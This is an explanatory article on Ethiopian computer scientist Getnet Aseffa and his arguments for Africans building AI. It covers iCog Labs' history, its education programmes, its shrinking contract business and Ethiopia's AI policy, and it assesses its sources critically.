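# Getnet Aseffa on Africa's part in building AI and AGI

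## Who is Getnet Aseffa, and where do his views come from?

Getnet Aseffa (also spelled Assefa or Asefa) is an Ethiopian computer scientist. He and the American researcher Ben Goertzel founded iCog Labs, a company in Addis Ababa that writes AI software for foreign clients, teaches young Ethiopians to program and takes part in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In interviews since 2013, Aseffa has argued that Africans should build AI as well as use it, and prepare for machines more capable than people.

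Getnet Aseffa's wish to build goes back to his childhood, when he was poor and repaired things for money. He came to expect superhuman machines later, because of a book he read as a student.

### From the workshop to Kurzweil

The fullest account of Aseffa's early life is *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* (2020), a profile by the science journalist Thomas Lewton for the media platform Emerge. Aseffa was born around 1986, judging by the ages journalists have printed, and grew up in a part of Addis Ababa with little electricity, clean water or health care. Two of his sisters died because the family could not find basic medicines. As a teenager he fixed cars, radios and computers in a workshop and wrote simple software for small businesses, which paid for school uniforms and books. He told Lewton that his motive was mostly "survival". He was already holding seminars in the local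 community hall on how he and his friends might change their circumstances.

Most public universities in Ethiopia had no computers, so he served two years in the military to get into the Defence Engineering College. There he had internet access day and night, a campus full of used computers, and aircraft he could open up and explore. He graduated in computer science in 2012, according to Emeline Wuilbercq's 2015 report for Le Monde Afrique, which Karas-Delcourt translated as *The Ethiopian AI Geeks Building Cutting-Edge Robots*.

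At the college, a friend pointed him to a February 2011 Time magazine article about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. Aseffa then read Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, he says, three times in one week. Kurzweil argues that computing power keeps doubling, so changes that look distant arrive sooner than people expect. He predicts that this will lead to the technological singularity, a time when machine intelligence surpasses ours and change becomes too fast to foresee. He dates it to 2045 and expects people to merge with their machines. For Aseffa, the book "created a roadmap from the past to the future". Lewton describes him as a transhumanist, someone who believes people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.

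### The seminars and Goertzel's visit

In 2011 Aseffa wrote to Amara Angelica, the editor of Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net. She sent him material, which he used for public seminars in Addis Ababa on AGI, the singularity, nanotechnology and self-driving cars. Goertzel wrote in *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (2012) that the seminars took place every one to three months and drew about 700 people each time. He repeated the attendance figure the same month in KurzweilAI's *AI and Ethiopia* (2012), but he is its only source, and the seminars took place before he arrived. Wuilbercq's figure of several hundred people at each seminar is safer.

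Angelica also introduced Aseffa to Goertzel, in February 2012. Goertzel had worked on AGI since the 1980s, when few researchers took the idea seriously, and his 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence* helped to spread the term. He first spoke to an audience in Addis Ababa over Skype, then visited for four days in September 2012 because Aseffa had asked him to help plan Ethiopia's first AI research laboratory.

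The main event was a seminar at Addis Ababa University. Goertzel thought Aseffa could have drawn a thousand people, but Aseffa limited the audience to between 50 and 70 to encourage discussion. It included lecturers, graduate students, administrators and a few senior officials. Over two and a half hours, Goertzel covered the singularity, AGI, machine learning, research on ageing and what AI might do for Ethiopia. The last topic interested the audience most. They were much less enthusiastic about human-level AGI and the abolition of ageing, which Goertzel attributed largely to religion, since many Ethiopians felt that such things went against a God-given order. Some engineers and scientists shared Aseffa's enthusiasm, but his view of the future was a minority one even among the audience he had chosen.

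The university, for its part, listed courses in AI and machine learning and had nobody on the staff who could teach them.

Some of the arguments Aseffa later made to journalists appear in Goertzel's article for KurzweilAI. One is leapfrogging, adopting a new technology without first using the older ones it replaced elsewhere. Another is that AI research is cheap to start because it needs only computers, clever programmers and an internet connection, while nanotechnology and robotics need expensive laboratories. Aseffa made the second point in almost the same terms in 2018. Goertzel says that several of the proposals in his talk came from Aseffa and other Ethiopians, so the overlap doesn't show that Aseffa took his ideas from Goertzel.

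### iCog Labs

Goertzel found that competent programmers in Addis Ababa earned about $100 a month. He was confident he could find Western firms to send them work, but few of the programmers knew much about AI, and their training needed funding. Sander Olson, an investor from Maryland, provided the seed money. This account comes from *Hello from Jeffrey Epstein's Foundation* (Goertzel, 2014), an email with a short history of the company. Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future* (2018) reports that the company started with $50,000 and four programmers. It first traded as Addis AI Lab. Each new programmer took online courses and worked with a partner from Goertzel's research team, usually in Hong Kong. Commercial contracts were to pay for the research.

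Goertzel wrote the email to a contact at the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The contact wanted to publish an article about the lab. Goertzel said in the email that the foundation had not funded iCog Labs. In a later statement, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he listed a donation of $25,000 in 2014 to "the AI Lab in Ethiopia", which may have arrived after the email. Aseffa took no part in that correspondence, and Goertzel's statement does not mention him.

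In an interview for Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018), Aseffa called iCog Labs an "AI outsourcing company", meaning that Ethiopian programmers do contract work for foreign companies. The company's profile on a jobs site, Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, gives examples from about the same time. For Hershey, the American chocolate maker, iCog Labs wrote a program that predicts trends. For BuildDirect, a Canadian seller of building materials, it was developing a customer-service chatbot trained on logs of earlier conversations. For the sweetener company Stevia First, it searched genetic data for links between genes and long life.

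The research side centres on OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source software project aimed at AGI, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Ethiojobs describes two of its parts, AtomSpace and MOSES. AtomSpace stores knowledge and lets a program combine separate facts and attach a degree of confidence to each. MOSES generates many small programs, keeps those that best fit the data, alters them and repeats the process. iCog Labs fixed bugs in OpenCog, added features and used the tools in paid work, including MOSES for the Stevia First genetic analysis.

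From 2017 the company also helped build SingularityNET, Goertzel's platform for AI services. Developers put their programs on the network and receive a digital token when somebody uses them. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company is meant to control, handles the payments. Programs can also pay to use one another, and the founders hoped that a large enough network of them would develop into a general intelligence. Engineers in Russia and Hong Kong worked on the platform too. Aseffa told Africanews that iCog Labs was "a core participant".

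Goertzel co-founded iCog Labs, led OpenCog and SingularityNET, and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong robot maker that became iCog Labs' best-known client. Aseffa's daily contact with AGI research has therefore come mostly through Goertzel's school of it.

The business was small relative to its fame. In 2015, Wuilbercq put its annual turnover at almost €140,000. Lewton counted more than 100 programmers in 2020, but Addis Fortune reported in January 2026 that the staff had shrunk to 55.

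The company put part of its profits into teaching. Anyone Can Code began as free training for schoolchildren, and by 2020 the company's clubs and summer camps had taught over 20,000 young people, according to Lewton. Solve IT is a national competition in which people under 28 use technology to tackle a problem in their own community. In a third programme, universities entered teams of small robots in a football tournament. Every university used the same robots, so the software decided the match.

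### When it began, and who founded it

Most sources, including the company's own profile, date iCog Labs to 2013, and it held its tenth-anniversary party on 10 May 2023, according to iCog Labs' *Archives for June 2023* (2023). Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Catches Fire in Ethiopia* gives the year as 2012. That article deserves some caution, because a nearly identical draft is among Epstein's released papers and the piece may have started as publicity. Most likely, the two men planned the lab in late 2012 and opened it in 2013. According to the podcast Habesha in Tech, Aseffa worked for several companies as a software engineer before he started his own, which leaves little time after a degree in 2012 unless he worked while he studied.

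The company profile names Aseffa and Goertzel as co-founders. Lewton calls Aseffa "the founder" and doesn't mention Goertzel in that role. But the online magazine Mindplex says that its chief executive, Hruy Tsegaye, co-founded iCog Labs in 2012. Tsegaye was a writer before he became Aseffa's colleague, and in November 2013 he published the earliest known interview with Aseffa. His *Artificial Intelligence In Addis* (2013) opens with his surprise on first hearing of such a company. That is hard to reconcile with having co-founded it a year earlier, though he has clearly been part of it for much of its life.

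The name "iCog" also causes confusion. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Betelhem Dessie*, introduces Dessie as founder and chief executive of "iCog", meaning the former coding school Anyone Can Code, which is now a separate company. GSMA's *AI in Ethiopia* (2025) describes that company as an affiliate of iCog Labs.

### How much of Sophia came from Addis Ababa

Sophia is a humanoid robot with a lifelike face that Hanson Robotics first showed in public in 2016. It visited Ethiopia in the summer of 2018 and greeted Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed with a little Amharic, a visit that made iCog Labs famous there. Accounts differ widely on how much the company contributed to the robot. Koba (2022), in *Getnet Aseffa, the Ethiopian transhumanist betting on AI for development*, makes the largest claim, that iCog Labs developed Sophia's "cognitive engine and emotional capabilities". Undark reports that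 the software was "partly developed" in Addis Ababa, and the French Treasury, in a survey of AI in the region, says only that the company took part in the programming.

The most specific list of iCog Labs' contributions comes from the company's own profile on Ethiojobs. According to the profile, its programmers worked on vision and perception for Hanson's robots: tracking eyes, recognising objects, identifying a speaker by voice and guessing the speaker's sex. Hanson Robotics also built OpenCog, to which iCog Labs contributes, into its robots for speech and decisions, and the talk of a cognitive engine may come from this. But Goertzel says that he led Sophia's software team, and the robot was Hanson's. Ethiopian programmers thus seem to have written useful components of a system that others designed and directed. Aseffa claimed about as much when he told Africanews "We have a part in developing"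 such robots.

### What he has said in public, and when

Aseffa has published little under his own name that anyone cites, so his views come mainly through interviewers.

| Date | Outlet | Form and main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Zoma, an Addis Ababa monthly | Interview by Tsegaye: AI research in Ethiopia, the singularity |
| November 2015 | Le Monde Afrique | Report by Wuilbercq: the lab, its obstacles, a teaching app |
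| May 2018 | Undark | Report by Lewton and Alice McCool: AI and Ethiopia's development |
| September 2018 | Africanews | News report: Sophia, internet access, support for developers |
| 2020 | Emerge | Profile by Lewton: his life, transhumanism, control of AI |
| July 2022 | We Are Tech Africa | Short profile by Koba |
| January 2023 | Habesha in Tech | Podcast in two parts: his career and the Ethiopian tech industry |

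The seven entries provide less evidence than their number suggests. Lewton contributed to two of them, including the one with the most on AGI, and Koba's profile takes its long quotation from Lewton's. The podcast is the only long conversation in which Getnet speaks for himself, so it should be the best source, but it has no transcript. Its published description covers his career, the difficulty of raising money and the need for mentors, but doesn't mention AGI. Most of the printed pieces are friendly, and their writers quote his forecasts more often than they question him about them.

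A search of the web and the news, including one query in Amharic, found no statement by Aseffa from 2024 to 2026. The newest report on the company, in Addis Fortune, quotes Tsegaye, now a product manager at the company, who gives his own opinions, not Aseffa's. Every printed interview with Aseffa in the table predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is unknown whether later language models have changed any of his views.

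## Why does he want a poor country to build AI?

In 2013 Aseffa told Tsegaye that the rest of the world had pulled far ahead of Africa because it knew how to apply computer science. He thought Ethiopia could leapfrog by doing the same. He added that the "absolute decider" of a country's future would be its ability to bring advanced technology into every part of its economy, including farming.

In 2015, Getnet said that Africans could skip stages of technological development, as they had when they bought smartphones and went online without first owning computers. "If not, when will we catch up, then?" he asked in the report that Karas-Delcourt translated. In other words, if Ethiopia repeats every step that the rich countries took, those countries will have advanced further by the time it finishes.

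Aseffa told Undark in 2018 that "we should not start from steam and railways," since others had already done that. The government was then seeking investment in factories. According to Undark's reporters, Aseffa wanted Ethiopia to skip manufacturing and invest in a high-tech workforce instead, though this goes further than his remark about railways. A few months later he told Africanews that, with enough support, AI and other innovations could help Ethiopia catch up with other countries and even overtake them.

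The starting point is weak because Western Europe and North America were much richer than Ethiopia before anyone had a computer, so computer science can't explain most of the gap. Poor countries can also catch up by the old path, since they can copy what richer countries have done, which is often quicker than inventing it. Undark's reporters themselves mention South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which grew rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s as workers moved from farms to factories and then to offices.

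Aseffa's colleague Tsegaye disagrees about copying. Olson interviewed him for the website Next Big Future in March 2016, in *African Researcher Wants to Bring Teaching Tablet to Ethiopian Children*. (Olson is probably the investor of the same name who provided iCog Labs' seed money.) Tsegaye said that Africans should stop playing "catch up", because by the time they have learned to make a Western product it is obsolete. His reason applies well to phones and software but poorly to cement or clothing, which change slowly.

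Aseffa also treats three claims as one: that AI is useful to poor people, that a country can skip manufacturing, and that Africans must make the tools themselves. A reader could accept any one and reject the other two.

### What AI can do for poor people

Aseffa's most developed example is YaNetu, an animated Ethiopian teacher who speaks Amharic and appears on a tablet. By late 2015, ten programmers at iCog Labs had worked on her for a year at the company's expense. She taught reading, writing and basic mathematics. Later versions were meant to answer children's questions, recognise their emotions and adapt lessons to how each child learned. Aseffa wanted to give away tablets in rural areas that were short of teachers, and he expected a tablet eventually to cost no more than a book.

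Tsegaye told Olson that the tablet would cost less than $40 and recharge in sunlight, with a touchscreen on one side and a low-power screen for reading on the other. The company had struggled to pay for dedicated programmers, so it had put student interns on the project. It was now asking the public for $90,000 to pay ten programmers, artists and curriculum designers for a year, according to IEET's *Goertzel Launches Indiegogo to create AI Tablets for African Children* (2016). Tsegaye admitted that the sum was too small. He also hoped to win the Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million competition for software that children in developing countries could use to teach themselves reading, writing and arithmetic.

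It is unknown how much the campaign raised or whether the team formally entered the competition. iCog Labs was not among the 11 semi-finalists that XPRIZE (2017) announced from a field of 198 teams. Some version of YaNetu existed by 2018, when Undark printed a photograph of schoolchildren learning to count with it. No later trace of it has turned up. Tsegaye predicted in 2016 that within ten years YaNetu would be the favourite teacher of many African children. In January 2026 he told Addis Fortune that iCog Labs, despite its reputation, had no product of its own.

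The idea behind YaNetu fared better than YaNetu itself. In the last round of the competition, XPRIZE ran a 15-month controlled field study of the finalists' Swahili teaching apps in 170 Tanzanian villages and awarded the prize to the teams whose apps produced the largest gains in learning. Carnegie Mellon University calls the competition a "proof of concept" for using tablets where children have no adequate school. The university is not a neutral judge, since one of the finalist teams was based there, but a controlled trial on that scale is much better evidence than anything iCog Labs produced for YaNetu. However, the trial supports teaching software in general, which can work with little or no AI.

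The same is true of the story Aseffa told Lewton for *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*. A young man in Gambela, one of Ethiopia's poorest regions, won a smartphone in a competition and downloaded programming lessons whenever he had a connection. His family produced only two litres of milk a day because nobody would buy more. He wrote an app that recorded the number and location of cows in nearby villages, then made a deal with the driver of a three-wheeled scooter. In what Aseffa called the "Uber of milk", the driver followed the shortest route the app could find, collecting surplus milk and dropping off feed.

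The story is a good example of what Aseffa wants, since a local person saw a local problem that no foreign company would have noticed. But Aseffa is its only source. He named neither the man nor the app, and three searches found no other mention of them. Counting cows and finding a short route are also ordinary programming. If the story is accurate, it shows the value of a cheap phone and a free course.

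Students at Mekelle University, in Ethiopia's far north, built a model self-driving tractor for Solve IT in 2018 and showed it to Undark's reporters in a flower bed, where it stopped and started. One of the students, Bisrat Seyoum, came from a family of subsistence farmers, and his father had told him that ploughing with oxen took enormous effort and still made no profit. The students imagined full-sized tractors that would avoid obstacles and measure soil moisture. The reporters noted that most Ethiopian farmers had no access to any tractor.

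The team reached the national final in Addis Ababa that September. In *Optimism amid challenges for IT innovators in Ethiopia*, Abdu described their entry more modestly, as a tractor that sows seed and is controlled by a computer in a room. It didn't win, and no later record of it has turned up. The prize of 75,000 birr went to three biomedical engineers from Jimma University for a device that measures the oxygen in a premature baby's blood and opens or closes the oxygen supply to match. The device cost 10,000 birr to build and met a need hospitals already had.

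The claim that technology can help poor people has good support, but Aseffa's own examples give less support to the narrower claim that AI can. More recent projects come closer to supporting it. The Ministry of Education has begun a pilot of an AI assistant that prepares lesson plans and exam questions for secondary-school teachers, according to Kana Television's *Offline artificial intelligence tool launched to help Ethiopian secondary school teachers*. It runs offline because 79 per cent of Ethiopian schools have no reliable internet connection. Its aim of making existing teachers' work easier is smaller and more practical than that of YaNetu, which was meant for places with no teacher.

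### Can a country skip manufacturing?

J.P. Singh, a political economist then at the University of Edinburgh, partly agreed with Aseffa when Undark's reporters put the question to him. He said industrial technology took a long time to spread and has still not reached some places, while mobile phones are almost everywhere, so developing countries have an opportunity. But he added that after every technological revolution "the political institutions have to catch up", and that politicians are often slow to see what is happening.

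Singh's comparison shows that digital technology spreads quickly, but it doesn't show that the technology can do what factories did for South Korea or Taiwan. Factories employed very large numbers of people who had left farms with little schooling. A phone lets a household do without a landline, but it doesn't provide jobs on that scale. iCog Labs, the best-known AI company in a country of more than 100 million people, employed 154 at its peak, while a single large clothing factory can employ thousands.

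Even the leap to smartphones is incomplete. In 2021 a smartphone cost almost 97 per cent of an average month's income in Ethiopia, according to GSMA, the association of mobile operators. About 35 per cent of Ethiopians were online in 2024, according to Addis Fortune. GSMA expects smartphones to reach 80 per cent of the population by 2030, fifteen years after Aseffa used the example, so he may prove right about the direction.

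He could make a better argument, that the old path of growth through low-wage manufacturing may be closing. Undark's reporters cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI, robots and digitisation could displace up to 30 per cent of the world's workers by 2030. If robots in rich countries can sew and assemble cheaply, low wages will attract fewer factories to Addis Ababa. But the same reasoning applies to programmers. AI agents increasingly do the kind of contract coding for foreign clients that is iCog Labs' main business, and a country that had given up on factories to pursue such contracts would now be badly exposed.

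Aseffa names no country that became rich without manufacturing, and in the interviews found he does not say what work most Ethiopian farmers would do instead. This is the least supported of his claims, but his case for AI does not depend on it, since a government can teach programming and attract factories at the same time.

### Who has to make the tools?

The smartphone is also an awkward example because Africans benefited from it by buying devices that companies elsewhere had designed and built. A country can leapfrog by adopting a technology it had no part in making, so Aseffa needs a separate reason for local production.

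Language is one reason. Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages, but only Amharic has much of a presence online, according to GSMA. Companies train language models mostly on text from the internet, so the models work worst in languages with little text online. GSMA estimates that Africa's thousands of languages make up 0.02 per cent of online content, while Awol, writing for the Ethiopian news site Shega, puts the share at 0.1 per cent.

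Leyu is an attempt to fill the gap. Dessie's company iCog, the affiliate of iCog Labs, built it to collect recorded speech in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali and Sidama. Native speakers submit recordings and text in response to prompts, and language experts check them. GSMA reports that speakers and experts both earn double the minimum wage. Dessie told Awol that researchers can use the data for free and companies pay for it. The business also plans to sell its own services and models built on the data. Goertzel and Dessie both presented Leyu in 2025 as a way for Ethiopians to take part in building AI. Most of what is known about Leyu comes from the two men and their colleagues, and iCog also did preliminary research for the GSMA report that praises it. But the work clearly needs Ethiopians, because it depends on people who speak the local dialects of languages such as Sidama.

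The work on the reading apps was divided differently. Their main developer, Curious Learning, grew out of an MIT Media Lab trial that gave tablets to children in two remote Ethiopian villages with almost no instructions. Tinsley Galyean, who co-founded the organisation in 2014, told Blanding, in *Could the power of curiosity end illiteracy*, that after about a year the children were reading about as well as pupils in a well-resourced kindergarten. A founder's recollection is weaker evidence than the Tanzanian study. Two local animators and three translators helped to produce five newer Ethiopian stories in six weeks, and iCog made them interactive, according to Ethiopia Reads' *A Giant Leap in Interactive Learning* (2025). Goertzel and Dessie said in 2025 that the reading apps had 85,000 active users. That figure is their own, and it counts children who open the app, whether or not they have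 learned to read. Still, simple apps made with a foreign partner seem to have reached far more children than YaNetu did.

The XPRIZE result also suggests that local language and content matter a great deal, but that the programmers can live elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University's *Finalist in Global Learning XPRIZE Lets Kids Teach Themselves Reading, Writing, Math* (2019) reports that two teams shared the prize, the British and Kenyan onebillion and the American and South Korean Kitkit School. Children in Tanzania could learn from software made largely abroad, provided that it was in Swahili.

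The remaining argument is about dependence. In September 2026, researchers at a workshop in Addis Ababa urged Africans to build their own foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular uses. One of the organisers, Yonas Minalu of Addis Ababa University, spoke of "systemic technological dependency" in Capital Newspaper's *Experts urge sovereign AI models tailored to African realities* (2026). A foreign model might work well in Amharic and still leave Ethiopians with no say over its price or rules. Aseffa shares that worry, and it is a better reason for building locally than the smartphone example.

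### Food, water and clinics

Aseffa has heard the main objection for years. In 2015 his relatives asked why anyone should develop futuristic technology while so many people were poor. In 2018 he complained to Undark that officials "think that advanced technologies are a luxury". In 2020 he told Lewton that other critics said AI couldn't be a priority while people lacked food, clean water and health care. "Most people don't agree that something like iCog Labs should exist in Ethiopia," he said.

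In 2018 he replied that AI is "crucial" but didn't say why. He had given a reason in 2015, when he said that AI may seem remote from African life but can improve living conditions through daily use. By 2020 he also accepted that the government must invest in basic services, and argued that AI could help with poverty alongside them. This is the most reasonable version of his position, but it is also a concession, because software can't replace everything a poor country lacks. His own sisters died for lack of basic medicines, which an app could not have supplied even if it had found the nearest pharmacy.

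Tsegaye's answer is more combative. When Olson asked whether direct aid would do more good than tablets, Tsegaye described his two years working for a government agency in Afar, a remote region in the north-east. He said officials and foreign staff spent much of the aid on salaries, allowances and workshops. In one village he saw a four-room school made of iron sheets that had no teacher, and he was told it had cost nearly half a million dollars. His figures are hearsay, but the missing teacher is a real problem that a tablet does address, though it does nothing for a village that needs a well.

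In 2015 iCog Labs received no state money and earned its income from foreign contracts, so it took nothing away from clinics and arguably brought in money that Ethiopia would not otherwise have had. The objection that AI takes money from basic needs has force only when Aseffa asks for public support, as he did in 2018. The government can't spend the same money on both AI and water, so he would have to show that AI does more good. He has offered examples and hopes but has not made that comparison.

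Okolo (2025) makes the critics' case more carefully in *AI is not Africa's savior*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. She criticizes "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve a society's problems. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, she attended a session whose sponsors included Google and came across a report there that called AI the "only way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. She points out that companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in such claims. Aseffa has the same interest because his company sells AI, though he has never called it the only way.

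Okolo wants African researchers to lead work on AI, and she favours small language models that run on phones, which is close to what Leyu's data is for. She also sees a possible benefit that Aseffa rarely mentions. A country that wants to take part in AI research has to invest in electricity, telecommunications and education, which would help its people even if the AI failed. But she insists that governments should work to meet these basic needs whatever their plans for AI.

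## What does he say holds African developers back?

As an employer, Aseffa has complained about the same basics that Okolo wants governments to improve. He emphasized skills in 2013, infrastructure in 2015 and money in 2018.

### Skills, power cuts and money

In November 2013 Aseffa told Tsegaye that a shortage of skilled workers was one of the industry's biggest challenges, especially in AI. He wanted to work with universities to address the shortage. His company had drafted a curriculum for a technical institute in Addis Ababa that planned to start a master's programme in AI by late 2014. A year after that date, Addis Ababa University was still preparing to start one.

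In 2015 Aseffa sounded more confident. "Our programmers have the same skills as Chinese, Americans and Europeans," he said in the report that Karas-Delcourt translated. He thought the only differences were the economic gap and daily problems such as power cuts and an erratic internet connection. His developers had at first lost hundreds of lines of code to power cuts, so they now backed up their work almost every minute. The company kept its servers in Germany.

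By 2018 he was talking mostly about money. Google, Facebook, Russia and China were all investing in AI, he told Undark with a smile, "not a hundred thousand dollars like us, but a million billion dollars." A few months later he gave Africanews the example of a child in Gambela who writes a program and wants to expand it across Ethiopia or the rest of Africa. A lender or sponsor would need to know what the program was worth, and nobody in Ethiopia could work that out. The investment office had no category for software developers or exporters, so it offered them no incentives.

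He added another complaint in June 2019, when the government cut off the internet nationwide to stop students cheating in exams. Dahir's report for Quartz Africa, *Ethiopia's tech startups are ready to run the world*, describes Aseffa in his office on the morning of the shutdown, wondering why his laptop wouldn't connect. Aseffa said clients in Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States lost trust in him because of shutdowns. This is the best supported of his complaints, because other companies said much the same. Staff at Apposit, a software company in Addis Ababa, had flown to Kenya during earlier shutdowns to get online.

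Aseffa's statements of 2013 and 2015 can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In 2013 he was describing the whole labour market, and in 2015 the people he had hired and trained. He may also have had different readers in mind, since a French newspaper could reach possible clients. He gave no test or comparison showing that his programmers were as good as foreign ones, but foreign clients kept paying for their work, so it was at least good enough for the price.

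In 2018 he also told Undark, "If you have a laptop and a brain you can do AI," adding that you also need an internet connection. But an entrepreneur told GSMA that a computer that costs $2,000 abroad can cost $5,000 or $6,000 in Ethiopia after import duties. A laptop is enough to write programs that use somebody else's model, but training a large model takes far more computing power. A technology company told GSMA that it could find data storage in Ethiopia but no computing power for training models, and that renting it abroad was very expensive.

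Aseffa was right that money was scarce, though the banks were probably a smaller part of the problem than he suggested. If a borrower stops paying, a bank can sell a building used as security much more easily than an unfinished app. Banks in rich countries are wary of lending against unfinished software too, and new software companies there usually raise money from investors who buy shares in them and accept that many will fail. Ethiopia has few such investors. The Global Innovation Index for 2024, which GSMA cites, ranks it 115th of 133 countries for investment, while Kenya is 31st.

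### Training paid for by foreign contracts

Aseffa's remedy for the skills shortage was teaching, which iCog Labs paid for with profits from its foreign contracts. The profits also paid for an accelerator, a scheme that helps new businesses get started. He wanted children to learn programming early, and in 2015 his next goal was to bring robotics into primary schools. By 2022 iCog Labs had signed agreements with 36 universities to share knowledge and work together on AI, according to Koba.

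*These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* reports that iCog Labs had taught 20,000 young people to program and use the internet by 2020. GSMA reports that by 2025 the affiliate iCog, the former coding school, had "reached" 36,000 in 17 cities over eight years. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since the second could include people who attended a single event. Still, 36,000 is a large number for an offshoot of such a small company. Neither figure shows how many people finished a course or found work as programmers, and no study of what became of them has turned up.

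The government now has a similar but much larger plan. Together with the United Arab Emirates, it aims to teach five million Ethiopians the basics of programming, data science and AI.

### Why iCog Labs shrank

The company's own size is a good test of whether contract work can pay for all this.

| Date | Size of iCog Labs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $50,000 and four programmers | Undark |
| 2015 | Turnover of almost €140,000 a year | Karas-Delcourt |
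| 2018 | A team 20 times as large as in 2013 | Undark |
| Before the pandemic | 154 employees, the peak | Addis Fortune |
| 2020 | More than 100 programmers | *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* |
| January 2026 | 55 employees and four active projects | Addis Fortune |

The plan worked well for several years. Then the staff fell by almost two-thirds, and the number of freelancers halved. Addis Fortune blames the pandemic and the remote work that followed it. A company like iCog Labs makes its money by finding programmers, checking their work and answering to clients who may never meet them. Once foreign firms were used to hiring over the internet, they could contract directly with Ethiopian specialists. The client could pay less and the specialist could earn more, because iCog Labs took no share.

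The company could rarely train replacements because its work was too specialised. This is a problem for a plan built on training, since the courses reached tens of thousands of beginners, while the contracts required a few people with years of experience.

Addis Fortune's account seems to rest mainly on Tsegaye, and the fall may have had other causes. The shutdowns Aseffa complained about probably contributed. Some of the fall may also be due to the coding school's move into a separate company, though it is unclear how many employees went with it.

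Tsegaye's admission that iCog Labs has no product of its own helps to explain why the loss of clients hurt so much. A contract company sells its programmers' time, so when a client leaves, that income stops and the company has no product to sell to somebody else. iCog's best-known work went into other people's robots and platforms, and it still does such work. One current project, for the Belgian company Nunet, finds idle computing power on phones and computers so that their owners can rent it out.

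Tsegaye said that a product would be "the next move", and the company is now turning to the Ethiopian market, where smaller newcomers are ahead of it. Addis AI, a young start-up separate from the old Addis AI Lab, has an Amharic-language assistant with 10,000 daily users. Hassab AI has only ten staff and five large clients, to whom it sells software that turns Amharic speech into text.

### Brain drain

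Searches found no direct statement by Aseffa on brain drain, the loss of skilled people to other countries or to foreign employers who hire them remotely. The issue is directly relevant to his plan.

GSMA describes the problem as serious. Graduates struggle to find jobs in Ethiopia, local salaries are low, and many developers work remotely or leave. One start-up said that young developers quickly reach mid-level and then go abroad, so there are too few senior people to guide the next group. GSMA draws this evidence from interviews and doesn't say how many developers have left.

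Ethiopia loses much less when a programmer works remotely for a foreign company than when she emigrates, though iCog Labs loses an employee either way. A programmer who moves to Toronto takes her skills and spending with her, but if she works for a Toronto company from Addis Ababa, she still pays rent there and can teach her neighbours.

GSMA also reports a concern that Ethiopia could become an outsourcing hub instead of developing AI for its own farms, clinics and schools. That is a fair criticism of iCog Labs, which for years did most of its work for foreign clients. Aseffa could reply that Ethiopian customers offered too little work, and that the foreign contracts paid for the classes.

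Pay gives some idea of how attractive foreign employers have become. In 2012 Goertzel estimated that a programmer in Addis Ababa earned perhaps $100 to $200 a month. In January 2026 Tsegaye said that freelancers were charging $25 an hour. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly $4,330 a month, or about 22 to 43 times Goertzel's estimate.

The real rise is smaller than this. Goertzel's figure was a rough estimate of what an ordinary programmer earned, made after a four-day visit. The $25 is what freelancers, some of them specialists, quote per hour, and Tsegaye also said that demand was low. Freelancers have weeks without work, get no paid leave and buy their own equipment. A dollar also bought more in 2012. But a freelancer who finds only 40 hours of paid work a month at that rate still earns $1,000, five to ten times what Goertzel reported.

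At $200 a month, a programmer cost little more than a dollar an hour, and Goertzel hoped that Western firms would come to iCog Labs largely because of this low pay. At $25 an hour, the company has lost much of that advantage. But if Aseffa's aim was to help young Ethiopians earn a living from technology, the rise in pay is partly a success.

### When AI writes the code

In January 2026 Addis Fortune reported industry experts' warning that AI might be able to code independently within five years. It happened sooner. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, usually for much less than the $200 an Ethiopian freelancer would charge for eight hours.

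This damages Aseffa's plan because contract income pays for the classes and many of the students might have found jobs doing contract work. Routine work is likely to go first. Beginners used to learn on those tasks, so losing them could also worsen the shortage of senior programmers.

But the same tools make it much easier to build things for Ethiopians. A young man in Gambela who knows which villages have surplus milk could describe the app he wants and get a working version without months of programming lessons. He would still need to know whether the app worked and how to persuade a driver to use it. The tools also make it worthwhile to write software for small markets, such as farmers who speak Sidama.

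Solve IT starts from local problems and teaches hardware and entrepreneurship as well as coding, so it looks like a better investment than a course that teaches only simple code. The same doubt about teaching only simple code applies to the government's plan for five million coders.

Ethiopians also need electricity, an internet connection and a way to pay before they can use these tools. GSMA reports that currency controls make it slow and costly for local companies to pay for foreign cloud services, and the same is probably true of subscriptions to AI coding tools. AI may therefore ease the skills shortage Aseffa described in 2013 but leave the obstacles he named in 2015 and 2018 largely in place.

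### What the government has done since 2018

Aseffa complained in 2018 that officials thought of advanced technology as a luxury, but he expected things to change "definitely" within one to three years. Abiy had just become prime minister, and Aseffa had high hopes of him because of Abiy's IT background.

Official attitudes did change. The government founded the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute in 2020 and adopted a national AI policy in 2024. In ENA's *Ethiopian AI Institute Becoming Africa’s Most Visible, Influential Institute, PM Abiy Says* (2025), Abiy credits the institute with patented systems for detecting breast cancer and coffee diseases, and with tools that translate between five Ethiopian languages. ENA, the state news agency, offers no independent test of these claims. Abiy also warned that Ethiopia would fall behind in AI, as it had in earlier technological revolutions,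 unless it fully committed. Aseffa had been making a similar argument for more than ten years.

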